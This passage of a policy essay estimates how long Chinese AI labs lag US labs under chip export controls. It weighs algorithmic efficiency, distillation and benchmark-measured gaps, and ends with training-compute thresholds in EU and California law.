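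This assumes that the smaller lab's compute never grows. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. If a Chinese lab kept up with that growth while its algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the combined improvement would be 4.1 × 3, or about 12 times a year, and the delay would fall to 11 months. The table gives the delay caused by a tenfold gap with and without this growth in compute.

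| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | T | Delay, compute fixed | Delay, compute growing 4.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and size fixed | 1.6 times | 18 months | 59 months | 15 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 times | 3.8 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
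| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months | 5 months |

The difference between the last two columns is roughly how many months controls could add by stopping Chinese compute from growing. It is 14 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only about five if it improves tenfold. Fast algorithmic progress therefore makes controls less valuable, but not useless.

No row in the table gives a delay of three months. If compute is fixed, a lab with a tenth of the compute could be 93 days behind only if efficiency improved more than 8,000-fold a year.

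### Who gains from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of getting more from each dollar of compute. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders also improve.

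When both American and Chinese labs benefit from more efficient algorithms, Chinese labs can reach existing capabilities with less compute, but the gap in effective compute stays the same. For example, if a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, an American lab that can run that many can reach it, while a Chinese lab limited to 10²⁵ cannot. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the Chinese lab can reach it too. The American lab can then train a model that would previously have needed 10²⁷ operations, so it still has ten times as much effective compute.

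Which effect matters more depends on the use. Epoch AI reports in its *Open-weight models* listing that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. An attacker doesn't need the world's best model for that. But a small lead can decide a contest between rivals, such as a cyberattack against a well-defended network.

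In Pilz and colleagues' model, followers can also catch up where there is a performance ceiling, beyond which better models add little. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute improves them very little. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, which would suggest that much everyday work is close to such a ceiling. It concedes that larger models still do better on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

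Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers use only models they train themselves. In practice, spending is growing, which favours American labs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Efficiency gains are also unequal, mostly in American labs' favour. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American engineers can copy them at once, while the leading American labs stopped describing theirs in detail years ago. Developers can also build on models trained by others, through distillation and open weights, which favours China.

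### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

If labs needed huge experiments to find new algorithms, a compute shortage would slow Chinese research as well as training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this by estimating the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible for a developer limited to the total operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to hardware as fast as eight H100s. China has hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so on this evidence controls can't do much to stop its researchers from finding better algorithms.

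But among improvements that used significant resources, the amount needed doubled each year, and counting improvements gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major one. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the size of the gains by training small models, changing one component at a time, and comparing the compute needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far below the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

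The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved more compute over the older LSTM design as the target accuracy rose. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the training runs of 2023 and account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. They attribute 88% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows, so a lab with little compute gains less from ideas of this kind, even though they may take little compute to find.

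Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations while the conclusions extend to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more, and that they leave out gains from better data and post-training. Still, the two studies are fairly consistent with each other. Barnett's result suggests that Chinese labs can invent or copy most methods, and Gundlach's suggests that American labs will benefit more from some of them. Neither result is a reason to expect efficiency to favour the side with less compute.

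### The gaps that researchers measure

The measured gap varies with the test. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four months behind on average in its general index of capabilities between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning.

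The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the previous GLM model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

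| Test | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | 93 days | December 2026 |
| General index, Epoch AI | 4 months on average | January–May 2026 |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | About 7 months | September 2026 |

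These figures compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of China with the United States, because China also has closed models and some open models are American. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Amazon has no trouble buying chips, so access to compute isn't enough to keep a lab near the front.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a gap that opens when a closed lab makes an advance and narrows when open labs copy it. DeepSeek-V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Raschka's figure of 93 days is the gap on a single date, so the average over a whole cycle could be larger or smaller.

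scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions that "the gap" can refer to. The backward-looking one is how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, and all the figures above answer it. The forward-looking one is how long the follower will take to reach today's leaders, which is what the delay formula predicts. The answers match if both sides keep improving at the same steady rate. If American compute pulls away, the forward-looking gap will grow first, and the backward-looking measurements will show it only later.

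### Why the gap is shorter than the formula predicts

Chinese labs use foreign chips as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia supplied more than half the AI cards that IDC counted in China in 2025, and Chinese companies could rent more abroad until the rules changed in November 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The gap for Alibaba or ByteDance may well be smaller.

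A final training run needs little hardware. At the 30% utilisation Huawei reported for one of its own runs, about 4,200 H100s could do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's pre-training in 90 days. That is half a percent of the compute Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. Controls on chip supply can't easily prevent one such run, but they restrict how many experiments come before it, how many labs can attempt one, and how many customers each lab can serve afterwards.

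Distillation probably explains much of the remaining difference between the predicted and measured delays. If it made up for a threefold shortfall in compute, a tenfold gap would act like a gap of just over threefold. With efficiency improving tenfold a year and compute growing on both sides, the predicted delay would fall from seven months to between three and four, close to the measured figures. Other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well, so the match doesn't prove that distillation is worth a factor of three. A lab that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can follow the leaders closely but not pass them.

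The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train models towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, and distilled models are especially prone to this. The private figure is therefore probably closer to the difference a user would notice on unfamiliar work, and it is also closer to what the formula predicts.

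Finally, the comparisons include only released models. If an American lab tests a finished model for three months before release and a Chinese lab publishes at once, the gap between the labs' capabilities is three months longer than measured. Labs that worry about distillation have another reason to offer their best models only to selected customers, which would also slow the copying.

### What Chinese developers say

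Chinese developers have not claimed that efficiency solves their compute problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, said more recently that the gap with the United States may be widening, according to Epoch AI. Developers have a reason to emphasize a shortage, since it helps them argue for state support, but their engineering choices are consistent with one. DeepSeek devoted much of its 2026 research to shrinking the KV cache, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* identifies computation, storage and bandwidth together as the main obstacle to cheaper service.

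American forecasts of the gap have been wrong in both directions. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But those were mostly general benchmarks, and Barry's October measurement of six to seven months falls within Amodei's range.

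The next stage may suit American labs better. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs a lot of compute, and a lab can't replace all of it with copied answers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A lab with too few chips to serve many customers would collect less of this feedback, and so could run short of training data. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years, and thinks American labs could widen it by using their own models to speed up research.

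### Laws that depend on training compute

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations, and as algorithms become more efficient, more capable models can be trained below that number. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rough count above, V4-Pro's pre-training used slightly fewer than that, and post-training may bring the total above the threshold. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek considers about as capable as V4-Pro before post-training, used less than half as many operations.

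California's 2025 law on frontier models covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ after 25 months if efficiency tripled every year, or after 12 months if it rose tenfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments must monitor more and more compute to detect the training of a given capability as efficiency rises. A fixed threshold still catches the largest developers, who keep increasing their training runs and, Pilz and colleagues argue, usually reach new capabilities first, but it gradually stops catching developers that reproduce those capabilities later. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover a growing number of small developers whose models pose no new risk.
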